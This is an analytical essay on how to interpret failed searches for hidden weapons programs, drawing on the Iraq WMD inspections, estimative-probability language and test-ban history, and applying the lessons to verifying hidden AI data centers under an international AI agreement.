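The sites included factories, ammunition depots, universities, presidential sites and private houses. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) states that its teams never gave notice, nearly always got in promptly, and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. By the end of February they had taken more than 300 chemical and biological samples, and the results available by then agreed with Iraq's declarations.

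Getting people to talk was harder. The inspectors asked for private interviews with 54 Iraqi scientists and got 14.

On March 7, in a speech published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei told the Security Council that the agency had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear program. He said that inspectors had seen no nuclear activity in the buildings that satellite images showed were new or rebuilt since 1998, and that industry at most sites had decayed badly. He also said that Iraq had produced design records showing that the tubes were for rockets, and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic.

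Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, was more guarded. He reported no sign of mobile or underground weapons facilities, but said that Iraq should have been able to provide more records of its old programs. Resolving the main remaining questions would take "months", he said, even if Iraq cooperated fully.

The inspectors did find some violations. They supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that Iraq had declared but that exceeded the permitted range, and they discovered 14 empty rocket warheads designed for chemical weapons. The warheads were at least 12 years old, so they were not evidence of an active program, but their discovery showed that inspectors could find small objects that Iraq had not declared.

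After the invasion, the United States and its allies sent their own team, the Iraq Survey Group, to look for the weapons. The *Case Study* in the 2005 report of the presidential WMD Commission, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, summarizes the group's findings. Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear program after 1991. It had no stocks of biological agents, no mobile laboratories for making them, and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. But the group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to recreate these capabilities once the UN lifted its sanctions.

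Some doubt remained even after the group searched Iraq under occupation. Its head, Charles Duelfer, told the Senate in 2004 that he thought there were no leftover stocks but could not rule them out, according to RFE/RL.

### The program that everyone missed

The distrust of clean results began with an earlier failure. In the 1980s, Iraq secretly worked on several ways of enriching uranium, including centrifuges and a method that separates uranium atoms with magnets. American agencies did not detect an organized weapons program, so in November 1990 they concluded that Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s.

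After the 1991 Gulf War, defectors and inspectors revealed an Iraqi weapons program far larger than any intelligence agency had thought. The agencies had treated a lack of evidence as strong evidence of absence, even though they were unlikely to detect the program.

Iraq then tried to hide what the bombing had not destroyed. Hussein Kamil, the official in charge of military industry, had documents and equipment collected and moved between hiding places. In early summer 1991, the IAEA confronted Iraq with evidence of enrichment work, and Iraq admitted to part of it. The full extent emerged only in 1995, when Kamil defected and inspectors obtained a large collection of papers and equipment. Iraq's biological weapons program also stayed hidden until that year, despite four years of inspections by UNMOVIC's predecessor, UNSCOM.

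The failure before 1991 was a poor guide to the miss probability in 2003, although analysts could reasonably conclude from it that Iraq was good at hiding things. The failure mostly showed what spies, satellites and visits to declared nuclear sites could overlook. The inspectors of 2003 could go anywhere without notice, and the IAEA had been studying Iraq's nuclear scientists, factories and suppliers since 1991. The inspections of the early 1990s would be a better comparison. They exposed enrichment within months but took four years to expose the biological program.

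### Weapons that nobody could account for

Iraq said it had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inviting inspectors, and it could not produce adequate records. For example, it claimed to have destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agents, and excavations accounted for 128 of them. The excavations supported Iraq's account but could not show how much biological agent it had made or destroyed, as the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) explains.

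American analysts treated such gaps as evidence of hidden stocks. According to the WMD Commission, their estimate of up to 500 tons of chemical agents came largely from discrepancies in Iraq's accounts and from its capacity to make more. But a government that had destroyed its weapons hastily and secretly would probably also have poor records, so the gaps were only weak evidence of hidden stocks. Missing AI chips are likewise only weak evidence of a hidden data center.

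Iraq could fail to meet its obligations without having any weapons, because the Security Council had told it to prove that it had disarmed. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, Blix (2003) said that other countries could not be confident that the old programs were over without better evidence from Iraq, but that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that missing items existed.

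### Finding nothing as a sign of good hiding

Suppose an analyst was 90% sure in November 2002 that Iraq had an active program, and thought inspectors would miss such a program 30% of the time. Clean inspections would lower the odds from 9:1 to 2.7:1, or a probability of 73%. A colleague who also started at 90% but thought Iraqi deception raised the chance of a miss to 95% would end at 89.5%.

The numbers here and in the next table are illustrative. The table shows how long the disagreement could last, assuming the searches are independent. If they shared a blind spot, the probability would fall more slowly or stop falling.

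| Miss probability | After one clean search | After five | Clean searches needed to fall below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 2% | 2 |
| 60% | 84% | 41% | 5 |
| 95% | 89.5% | 87% | 43 |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | No number is enough |

Some analysts went further and treated the failed searches as support for their belief. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis 2010), a study by a political scientist who had advised the CIA, cites a CIA memo about biological weapons plants. In the memo, analysts reasoned that "years of fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the plants were well hidden.

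This reasoning is partly right. Suppose the analyst thinks that a program, if one exists, is equally likely to be well hidden, with a 95% chance that the search misses it, or poorly hidden, with a 30% chance.

| Possibility | Before any search | After one clean search | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-hidden program | 45% | 64.5% | 77.5% |
| Poorly hidden program | 45% | 20.4% | 0.2% |
| No program | 10% | 15.1% | 22.3% |

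The total probability of a program falls from 90% to 85% after one clean search and 78% after five. The probability of a well-hidden program (top row) rises, because clean searches are strong evidence against a poorly hidden one, but the probability of no program rises by a larger factor. An analyst who looked only at the top row might think the searches were confirming the program.

The analyst also must not count the same clean result twice. The table already accounts for the growing suspicion that any program is well hidden. If the analyst switches to a 95% miss probability because the inspectors found nothing, and then applies that figure to the same search, the probability that a program exists comes out at 89.5% instead of 85%.

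### When a belief becomes immune to evidence

Clean searches don't lower the probability of a hidden program if the prior or the miss probability is exactly 100%. Analysts rarely claim either figure, but they can behave as if they held one. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the WMD Commission that they could not envision having concluded that Iraq was not rebuilding its program unless they had specific information from a very well-placed and reliable human source. By that standard, no number of clean inspections could have persuaded them.

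A belief is also immune to evidence if its holder would count every possible result in its favor. That is a mistake, because a result can raise a probability only if the opposite result would have lowered it.

The dispute over the aluminum tubes came close to this. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a likely "cover story". Iraq would probably have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement was weak evidence either way. But the tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. That match was much more likely if the tubes were for rockets, and the analysts effectively disregarded it. The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that almost nothing could disprove.

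Deception can still be a good explanation for finding nothing if analysts test it by asking whether there are recent examples of such deception and what they would expect to see if there were nothing to hide. Jervis found that American and British agencies asked neither question, and that they did not base their view on a recent series of exposed deceptions. When the agencies intercepted orders telling Iraqi bases to remove traces of banned weapons, they assumed that Iraq was hiding an active program. The orders would also have made sense if Iraq was trying to show that it had given up its weapons.

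More searching can produce false signs of activity. American satellite priorities began to shift in 2001, and in 2002 the satellites took more than twice as many images of suspected Iraqi weapons sites as before the shift. Analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown, and some of the activity they reported at ammunition depots may have seemed new only because they had more images.

### Choosing the miss probability first

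Analysts can guard against explaining away a clean inspection by recording, before the search begins, the probability that inspectors would miss a program that exists. Together with the prior, this commits them to a forecast. If the prior is 90% and the miss probability is 30%, the chance that inspectors find something is 63%. If the miss probability is 95%, that chance is only 4.5%. An official who predicts that inspectors will expose a program therefore cannot consistently claim later that they had almost no chance of doing so. Anyone who believes the miss probability is 95% should say beforehand that clean inspections will prove very little.

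Before searching for hidden data centers, an agency could record the probability that it would miss a facility of each size, along with the test results that support each estimate. It could also list the discoveries that would justify changing the estimates, such as evidence that the state knew the inspectors' schedule or had disguised a building they visited. Without such a discovery, the agency would keep its original estimates. If a change were justified, someone who had not seen the search results could make it.

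Iraq shows why each type of weapons program needs its own estimate of how likely inspectors are to miss it. Enriching uranium takes large plants and specialized equipment, while a biological weapons laboratory can be small. If inspectors would miss a nuclear program 20% of the time and a biological one 80% of the time, clean inspections would lower a 90% prior to 64% for the nuclear program but only to 88% for the biological one.

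### Tips that led nowhere

Clean inspections were also evidence about the intelligence that had made people suspicious. About a dozen countries gave UNMOVIC information, and inspectors used much of it to choose sites. Blix told the Security Council in March that he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

Suppose an agency is 70% sure that a source is reliable. Tips from a reliable source lead to a find 40% of the time, and tips from an unreliable one never do. After five tips without a find, the agency should be only about 15% sure that the source is reliable. If the source's reports helped set the 90% prior, the agency should lower that prior as well.

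A failed search matters most when several beliefs depend on one source. Nearly all the American intelligence on Iraq's mobile biological laboratories came from an Iraqi defector known as Curveball, who had made it up. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that chemical weapons specialists had been starting to think Iraq did not have much of a program. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because a country hiding biological weapons would probably be hiding chemical ones too. Failing to find the mobile laboratories should therefore have weakened the case that Iraq had either kind of weapon.

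### How reasonable was the distrust?

Suspicion of Iraq was still defensible in March 2003. A person who accepted the 90% prior and trusted the inspectors fairly well would still have put the chance of an active program at 73%. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had lied to inspectors for years and was still making it hard for scientists to speak freely. About four-fifths of the sites that inspectors visited were already known to earlier teams, and Blix wanted more time.

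The 90% starting probability is the weak point. In a 2004 critique, the Carnegie Endowment described American assessments as fairly reasonable until 2002. In early 2002, the agencies agreed that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's weapons capacity. They had no direct evidence that chemical or biological weapons remained, though they thought some might. If an analyst had taken this to mean a 50% chance of an active program, and kept the 30% chance that inspectors would miss one, the estimate after the inspections would have been 23%.

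Many other Western intelligence services also thought that Iraq possessed banned weapons, but their agreement added less support than it seemed to. The WMD Commission notes that the services had shared reports, and even analysis, without always revealing the sources. Several services could therefore repeat one person's claim and appear to confirm one another.

Iraq's obstruction was ambiguous too. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted relief from sanctions but also wanted to look strong at home and abroad. So he destroyed the weapons but left others unsure whether he still had them. American analysts did not seriously consider this explanation, though the WMD Commission doubts that it would have changed their conclusion.

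### What the inquiries concluded

A British committee under Lord Butler, which reported in July 2004, was surprised that neither policymakers nor intelligence agencies had re-evaluated their intelligence in early 2003, as the inspections' negative results accumulated (the finding is reproduced by Global Policy Forum). The committee also criticized an over-reliance on questionable human sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). It found no deliberate distortion by politicians, although intelligence had gone to its "outer limits", according to a summary published by the Acronym Institute.

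The WMD Commission faulted American analysts for letting a reasonable suspicion of Iraq become a presumption, demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons, and dismissing evidence that suggested it had none. It thought they could and should have come much closer to the truth. The Arms Control Association notes that a Senate committee had made a similar criticism of that presumption in 2004.

Jervis agrees that analysts took deception for granted and that their belief was nearly impossible to disprove. But he thinks the official inquiries wrongly assumed that a wrong answer must have come from bad methods. He argues that, at several points, the mistaken conclusion explained the available information better than the correct one did. In his view, better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed. The calculation that ends at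 73% fits that view, but the one that starts from 50% does not.

The inquiries' critics disagree most strongly about whether political pressure changed the analysts' judgments. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it had, and Jervis also rejects pressure as the explanation. The Carnegie Endowment objected in 2005 that the commission's own report describes two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning Curveball. Their treatment is troubling, but at least one of them raised these doubts in Iraq after the invasion, so the episode is indirect evidence about the 2002 estimate.

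The timing is a better reason to doubt that a habit of suspecting deception fully explains the analysts' judgment. They had known about Iraq's concealment since the early 1990s, yet as late as December 2000 they reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear program. Their view began to change in 2001, when they learned about the tubes. Either the tubes alone or the tubes and the approach of war must have influenced them as well.

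### The decision to go to war

Analysts told the WMD Commission that they had leaned toward the worst case because American troops might soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. They did not explain this in the estimate. Assuming the worst is sensible when deciding whether to give soldiers protective suits, but it is misleading in a statement of what is probably true, because it mixes how harmful an error would be with how likely it is.

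Whether a better estimate would have prevented the war is much less clear. The White House had asked for a public paper on Iraq's weapons in May 2002. The agencies wrote the classified estimate only after senators requested it in September, and they had about three weeks. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* points out that the public campaign for war had already begun by then. Jervis doubts that any estimate faithful to the available information would have changed the decision. The WMD Commission could not settle the question because it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used intelligence, according to a passage quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*.

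For a leader who was still undecided in March 2003, the case for more inspections depended heavily on the miss probability. If the probability of an active program was 73% and the miss probability was 30%, another equally good and independent round of inspections would have had about a 51% chance of finding the program. If it found nothing, the probability of a program would have fallen to 45%. That was a strong reason to give Blix the months he wanted. A leader who believed the miss probability was 95% would have given another round less than a 5% chance of finding anything, and would have seen little point in waiting.

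## Reporting the remaining doubt and deciding whether to accept it

After a failed search, analysts have to tell a government how likely it is that a hidden facility exists, and the government has to decide whether to accept that risk. Vague wording can mislead the government even when the analysts' probability is sound. Whether a given probability is low enough to accept depends on what a hidden facility could do and what the alternatives are.

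### Words for small probabilities

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what the phrase meant. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, while the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of attack.

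Kent proposed fixed meanings for such phrases. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" would mean 7%, give or take about 5. American analysts now use a scale from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), a set of standards revised in 2015, and British analysts use a similar "probability yardstick". The table gives each of the three scales' wording for the low probabilities that usually follow a failed search.

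| Probability of a hidden facility | Kent's scale | ICD 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No term | No term | Remote chance |
| 3% | Almost certainly not | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
| 7.5% | Almost certainly not | Very unlikely | No term |
| 15% | No term | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 30% | Probably not | Unlikely | Unlikely |

All three scales are coarse near zero. If a search lowered the probability of a hidden facility from 4% to 0.4%, a British analyst would call it a "remote chance" both before and after, even though the risk had fallen by 90%. Kent's scale uses the same phrase for 3% and 10%, though a government might accept a 3% risk but not a 10% risk.

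### Likelihood and confidence

ICD 203 also separates likelihood, which is how probable something is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgment is, including the quality of the sources and reasoning. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to merge them.

The distinction between probability and confidence matters a great deal for negative findings. After a poor search of a state that was never likely to cheat, analysts should say that a hidden facility is very unlikely, but their confidence in that estimate might be low because it depends almost entirely on the prior. "We have high confidence that there is no hidden facility" could mean that the probability of one is tiny, that the search was excellent, or both. The 2002 estimate on Iraq was open to this confusion because it attached confidence levels to its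 main judgments without giving probabilities.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study national security decisions, suggest that analysts make their confidence in an estimate more concrete by describing how far it might move if they learned more. A 3% estimate that one more search could raise to 30% might justify the same decision today as a 3% estimate that hardly anything could change, but only the first gives a government much reason to wait for more information.

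### How readers interpret the words

Fixed definitions help only if readers use them. Wintle and colleagues tested this in *Verbal probabilities* (2019), an online experiment in which 924 people read statements containing the ICD 203 terms. Readers who saw no definitions gave interpretations that matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Letting people open a table of definitions or hover over the word to see them made little difference. Putting the range in brackets right after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the match to 66%.

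Even then, a third of the interpretations were wrong. Readers may also tend to err in one direction. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which uses a similar scale. The volunteers generally took the terms to be less extreme than the panel intended, so they read "very unlikely" as a higher probability than the panel meant. Their interpretations also varied with what they already believed about climate change. If this also happens in arms control, an official who distrusts a rival will see more risk in "very unlikely" than a colleague who doesn't, and neither will notice that they are reading the phrase differently.

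### Should analysts give numbers?

The obvious remedy is to give the number. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue for this in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), using the hunt for Osama bin Laden. In 2011, advisers gave President Obama estimates ranging from 30% or 40% to 95% that bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama later described the odds as 50–50. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that disagreement among advisers doesn't make the odds even. If Obama had to decide immediately, he needed the best single estimate he could form from their views. The spread was relevant to whether he should delay the raid and collect more intelligence.

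Critics reply that numbers look more precise than they are. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official, has asked what the real difference is between a 6 in 10 and a 7 in 10 chance. In 2007, the National Intelligence Council said it avoided exact figures because they would imply more rigor than its analysts intended.

Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to probability categories like those in ICD 203. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions had contained information. But the tournament's questions usually had clear answers within months, which let forecasters learn from their mistakes. An analyst who assesses hidden data centers may never find out whether an estimate of 3% was reasonable.

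Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) also ran experiments to test the fear that numbers would make officials reckless. National security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those who received words. But people who had to produce numbers became more overconfident, especially the least accurate among them.

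A rounded number with a range seems better than words alone, at least inside a government. The case is weaker for an international inspectorate's public reports. A probability that a state is cheating has to include a prior about the state's intentions, and an inspectorate that published its prior for each member would soon lose their cooperation. Opponents of an agreement could also quote "a 3% chance of cheating" as an accusation. An inspectorate can avoid most of these problems by publishing the probability that its search would miss a hidden data center, which it can support with tests, and letting each government apply its own prior.

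### What the IAEA's conclusions assert

The IAEA reports negative findings every year without giving probabilities. Its wording depends on what each state has agreed to. Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material. Many also have an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, so they can look for material the state did not declare.

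| The state's agreements | What the IAEA reports finding | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | No indication that declared material was diverted, and no indication of undeclared material or activities | *All* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| The same, evaluation still under way | No indication that declared material was diverted | *Declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
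| Comprehensive agreement only | No indication that declared material was diverted | *Declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement covering particular items, as in India, Israel and Pakistan | No indication that those items were diverted or misused | *Those items* remained in peaceful activities |

The first row is the "broader conclusion", which the IAEA has drawn for a little over 70 states in recent years. It is the only one that covers hidden material. The second conclusion covers "declared nuclear material" rather than "all nuclear material", a difference that is easy to miss, so the IAEA could truthfully draw it for a state with a secret enrichment plant. For many years, the IAEA warned more explicitly about Iran, reporting that it could not provide credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material or activities.

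"No indication" describes only what the IAEA's search found. To conclude from it that nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities", a reader needs to know how likely the IAEA was to see an indication if something was wrong, and the annual statement does not give that probability. The conclusions are still useful because governments can see from them which question the inspectors tried to answer. An AI inspectorate could likewise use one standard wording to report that declared data centers complied with the rules and another to report that it also looked for undeclared ones.

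Who draws the conclusion can also vary. Panda and McKeon (2026) warn in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who work on AI often mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that states' civilian nuclear programs are civilian, whereas the parties to an arms control treaty judge for themselves whether what they observe is consistent with the rules. A US–China deal on AI could follow the second pattern, with each government writing its own assessment of the same search.

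### A model statement

The statement below is one that a national agency might give its government about the imaginary country assessed earlier. All the figures are illustrative.

> The agency estimates a 3% probability that an undeclared facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more was operating on the country's territory on June 30. Reasonable estimates run from 1% to 10%, mainly because people disagree about how likely such a facility was before the search. The agency considered prior probabilities from 2% to 21%. Inspectors searched the whole country and visited every site that raised an alarm, but in tests on 20 concealed sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, the same methods missed eight. The agency also assumed a 10% chance that a hidden facility would be somewhere none of these methods could detect, and nobody has tested that assumption. The search was weak evidence about smaller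 facilities. The probability of an undeclared facility of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more is about 10%, with a range from 3% to 35%. A credible report from an insider, the disappearance of 10,000 chips from declared sites, or worse results in a repeat of the tests would raise these estimates. A chip audit that left fewer than 10,000 chips unaccounted for would reduce the 3% estimate almost to zero. Without a new search, that estimate will rise by about one percentage point a year because the country could build a new facility in that time.

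The agency rounds the calculated 2.8% to 3% because the inputs are too imprecise to justify a decimal place. In its statement, it also lists the miss rates separately, so that readers with different priors can work out their own probability, and commits in advance to what would count as evidence.

If the agency wanted to add a phrase from ICD 203, it would have to choose between "almost no chance", which fits its best estimate, and "very unlikely", which fits the top of its range. It could reasonably leave both out.

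### Adequate and effective verification

Governments have never required certainty from arms control verification, though some politicians have. In 1979, Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended the SALT II treaty on US and Soviet missiles by saying that verification was "adequate" if the United States could detect cheating large enough to threaten its security in time to respond. The Reagan administration preferred the word "effective", which its arms control adviser Paul Nitze defined in 1988 as detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit.

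These definitions are nearly the same, although Reagan officials presented theirs as stricter. The George H. W. Bush administration added in 1992 that verification should reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate danger. Such a pattern might show that a state was testing the system or preparing for something larger.

To apply Nitze's test to hidden data centers, a government needs to know the size of the smallest facility that would matter, how long that facility would take to matter, and how long a response would take. Timing matters because a government gets "information, not a warning", as Daley puts it, if it finds a prohibited training run after the model has been trained and copied.

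By this test, a search can also be acceptable even if it misses things. If a site with 500 chips could do no harm, a 95% chance of missing it is acceptable. But it is difficult to get both sides to agree on what would do harm. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, but not to a single one. Even when an instrument's error rate can be measured, politicians decide which errors are acceptable.

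### Three inspections or seven

The best-known case of such a disagreement is the 1963 dispute over a complete nuclear test ban, in which Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Inspectors would have visited the sites of some underground events that seismologists could not classify as either earthquakes or explosions.

Both figures came out of bargaining and domestic politics. The United States had wanted 20 inspections a year in 1960 and lowered that number in stages, partly because seismology was improving. The Soviets saw every inspection as a chance to spy. Khrushchev believed that American negotiators had privately indicated they would accept two to four, though they denied this. He had persuaded his government to accept three and felt that the Americans had made him look foolish. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where critics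 thought even seven was too few.

A made-up example shows how much the difference might have mattered. Suppose there were 40 unidentified events a year, including any secret tests, and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random and always recognized a test site when they visited it.

| Secret tests in the year | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
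| 1 | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 34% | 64% |
| 10 | 59% | 89% |

Neither three nor seven inspections would have reassured someone who feared a single secret test. Someone who thought the Soviet Union could gain an advantage only from a long series of tests might have accepted three. If a state lost four times as much by being caught as it gained by cheating, a 20% chance of detection would deter it, and either number of inspections would then deter a series of five tests but not a single test. The four extra inspections mattered only to people with particular beliefs about which violations were dangerous and how much the Soviet Union feared exposure.

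The two sides also disagreed about how easily a state could hide a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. Daley describes how opponents of the ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to dig the cavity and contain the explosion without anyone noticing. How much the weaker signal would help a state cheat depended on assumptions that nobody had tested well.

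The treaty the two sides signed that August did not ban underground tests. Over the next three decades, the United States and the Soviet Union legally carried out more than a thousand of them. A ban with three inspections might have failed to stop a few secret tests. Refusing that ban did not prevent Soviet testing, though the Americans may have had other good reasons to refuse, such as wanting to keep testing their own weapons.

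### How much hidden compute is tolerable?

The AI Futures Project makes the most developed argument that some hidden AI computing capacity is acceptable. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculated that a state using a hidden 1.5% of computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The argument depends on how much a shortage of chips slows AI research. Larsen gives the group's best guess that a project with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long to go through an intelligence explosion, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Suppose a leading company had 15% of the world's computing power and would need two years to reach a decisive system if nobody restrained it. A hidden project with 1.5% would then need about 12 years, with an interval of 7 to 16.

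That range is wide enough to affect the conclusion. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the two countries make their deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, 11 years later. A hidden project that needed 12 years would finish too late to matter, but one that needed seven would finish four years before the delay ended. The chance of finding it in time changes less. The invented detection rates used earlier give searchers a 44% chance of finding a project in its first two years and a 10% chance in each later year. If the response takes a year, searchers would have a 63% chance of finding the seven-year project in time and a 78% chance of finding the 12-year one.

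The estimate also assumes that the hidden project has to do most of the work itself. Larsen lists two possible shortcuts as open research problems. A state might steal the weights of a declared model (the numbers that make up the trained system) or train its own model on the declared model's outputs. Either could save years, so the amount of hidden compute a government can tolerate depends partly on computer security at the declared sites.

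### When algorithms improve

The main objection is that better algorithms let a smaller facility do the same work. Epoch AI measures this by compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of 2 means developers can reach the same performance with half the computing power. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find gains of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10.

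These gains multiply. Suppose the smallest facility that matters when an agreement begins has 10,000 H100-equivalents. Five gains of 1.2 and one of 2 would lower that size to about 2,000, while a single gain of 10 would instead lower it to 1,000. In the model statement, the probability that matters to the government would then rise from about 3% to about 10%, even though nobody had built anything and the search results had not changed.

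The tolerable size might shrink more slowly than this, for two reasons. First, Epoch AI has investigated whether the most important algorithmic advances depend on having a lot of computing power. If they do, a small hidden project would gain less from them than a large company would. Second, the hidden project's capability relative to declared systems may be what matters. Under an agreement like *AI 2040*, declared companies would use the same improvements, so a hidden project would have to overtake improving systems. This second reason would not apply under a complete halt, because the declared systems would stay the same and every improvement would help the hidden project catch up or move ahead.

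Limiting the world's chips would not necessarily solve the problem, because a hidden stock matters more when everyone else has less. According to *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* (2019), a University of Maryland working paper, negotiators who lack information about a rival often try to reduce the risk by cutting arsenals. Larsen mentions a similar proposal to hold back AI mainly by limiting compute. This would leave companies with less unused capacity to turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. But a hidden 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be 0.75% of a world total of 200 million and 7.5% of a total of 20 million. Even the roughly 660,000 that smugglers are estimated to have moved into China by the end of 2025 would exceed 3% of the smaller total.

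Astral Codex Ten accepts that algorithms and chips will eventually improve until a few scattered computers could train a dangerous system, after which no agreement between distrustful states could be verified. Preventing that might require very intrusive controls. The essay concludes that states should use an agreement to make AI safe within a decade or two, while the hidden share is still tolerable. This is a sensible response to a limit that keeps falling, but it makes the agreement depend on safety research finishing in that time.

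### The price of more assurance

Panda warns against worst-case thinking, such as responding to the remaining doubt by demanding that verifiers find everything. But Panda acknowledges that the more harm a technology could do, the harder it is for governments to stop thinking about the worst case.

People who reason from the worst case usually apply it to only one side of the choice. Suppose an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and an agreement leaves a 3% chance of a hidden project that would be just as dangerous. The risk from the hidden project is then 0.3% (3% of 10%), compared with 10% without the agreement, so the agreement is safer however terrible the catastrophe would be. The agreement could still be the worse choice if it made one side stop while its rival gained a lasting lead. A government therefore has to compare the risks with and without the agreement,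 not just look at the 3%.

More assurance also has drawbacks. Daley argues that a monitor who can tell whether a data center is obeying the rules may also learn how fast a state can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites serve its military. If the state restricts access for this reason, doubt remains, and opponents of the agreement use it to demand more access. Better AI tools can worsen the problem because they extract more secrets from the same data. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

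This problem is more serious for declared sites than for hidden ones, because foreign satellites can look for hidden sites without anyone entering a building. But it still applies to visits to suspicious buildings, some of which will turn out to be military sites unrelated to AI.

Daley suggests that verifiers should have to show what else their methods reveal, and that the inspected state should be able to check what they collected. Daley also suggests that the two sides test claims about evasion before those claims become negotiating positions, using threat models agreed in advance, disclosed funding, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. Such tests could have narrowed the argument over underground cavities, but they would not have settled how many inspections to accept.

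*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum in November with contributors from both countries, also begins by turning broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and recommends developing the methods through research that both sides trust. It also says that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others. For hidden data centers, that suggests starting with a claim about large sites, which searchers can already test fairly well, and extending it to smaller ones as the methods improve. However, the smallest dangerous size may fall faster than the smallest size searchers can detect.

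### Pricing one more search

A government that is unsure whether to accept the remaining doubt can often pay for another search. The search is worth paying for if its result could change what the government does and the expected benefit of that change exceeds the cost.

Suppose a government would lose $100 billion if it stayed in an agreement while its rival had a hidden facility of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Suspending the agreement would cost the government $5 billion and remove the risk of that loss. The expected cost of staying is $100 billion multiplied by the probability that such a facility exists, so the government should stay if that probability is below 5%. The analyst who assessed the imaginary country put it at 2.8% and would stay, while the sceptic put it at 9.5% and would suspend.

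The table uses the earlier results for a second search and a new method. The last column shows the most each step is worth. All figures are illustrative.

| Who decides | Next step | Probability if nothing turns up | Decision then | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Second search | 1.5% | Stay | $1.2 billion |
| Sceptic | Second search | 5.4% | Suspend | Nothing |
| Sceptic | New method | 5.7% | Suspend | Nothing |
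| Sceptic | Both | 3.2% | Stay | $1.4 billion |

For the analyst, a second search is valuable only because it might find something. The chance that a large facility exists is 2.8%, and a second search would have a 46% chance of finding it if it does, so the chance of a discovery is about 1.3%. A discovery would save $95 billion by letting the government suspend in time. A clean result wouldn't change the government's decision to stay, though it might be comforting.

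For the sceptic, only a clean result could change the decision, and a single one isn't enough to bring the probability below 5%. The second search and the new method are therefore useful only together, and an official who considered each separately would reject both. There is a 79% chance that neither finds anything, in which case the sceptic can stay at an expected cost of $3.2 billion instead of paying $5 billion to suspend.

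Even a perfect search would be worth at most about $2.7 billion to the analyst and $4.5 billion to the sceptic. Officials can calculate these limits without knowing anything about the search, and no claim about a proposal's accuracy can justify it if it costs more than the limit.

The results depend heavily on what the government could do about a hidden data center if it found one. If it could do nothing, the discovery would have no value. Leaving the agreement would not remove a rival's data center, so some of the harm could remain. If suspension removed only half the harm, the threshold for suspending would rise to 10%, and the sceptic, at 9.5%, would now stay in the agreement. A second search would then be worth about $2.0 billion to the sceptic instead of nothing, because finding a facility would change the decision.

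The downsides of a search include any delay it causes and any secrets it exposes, as well as its use of the inspectors' budget. This calculation leaves out the benefit of deterrence, so it is suitable for deciding whether to add a search after the regular ones have failed, but not whether to keep the regular ones.
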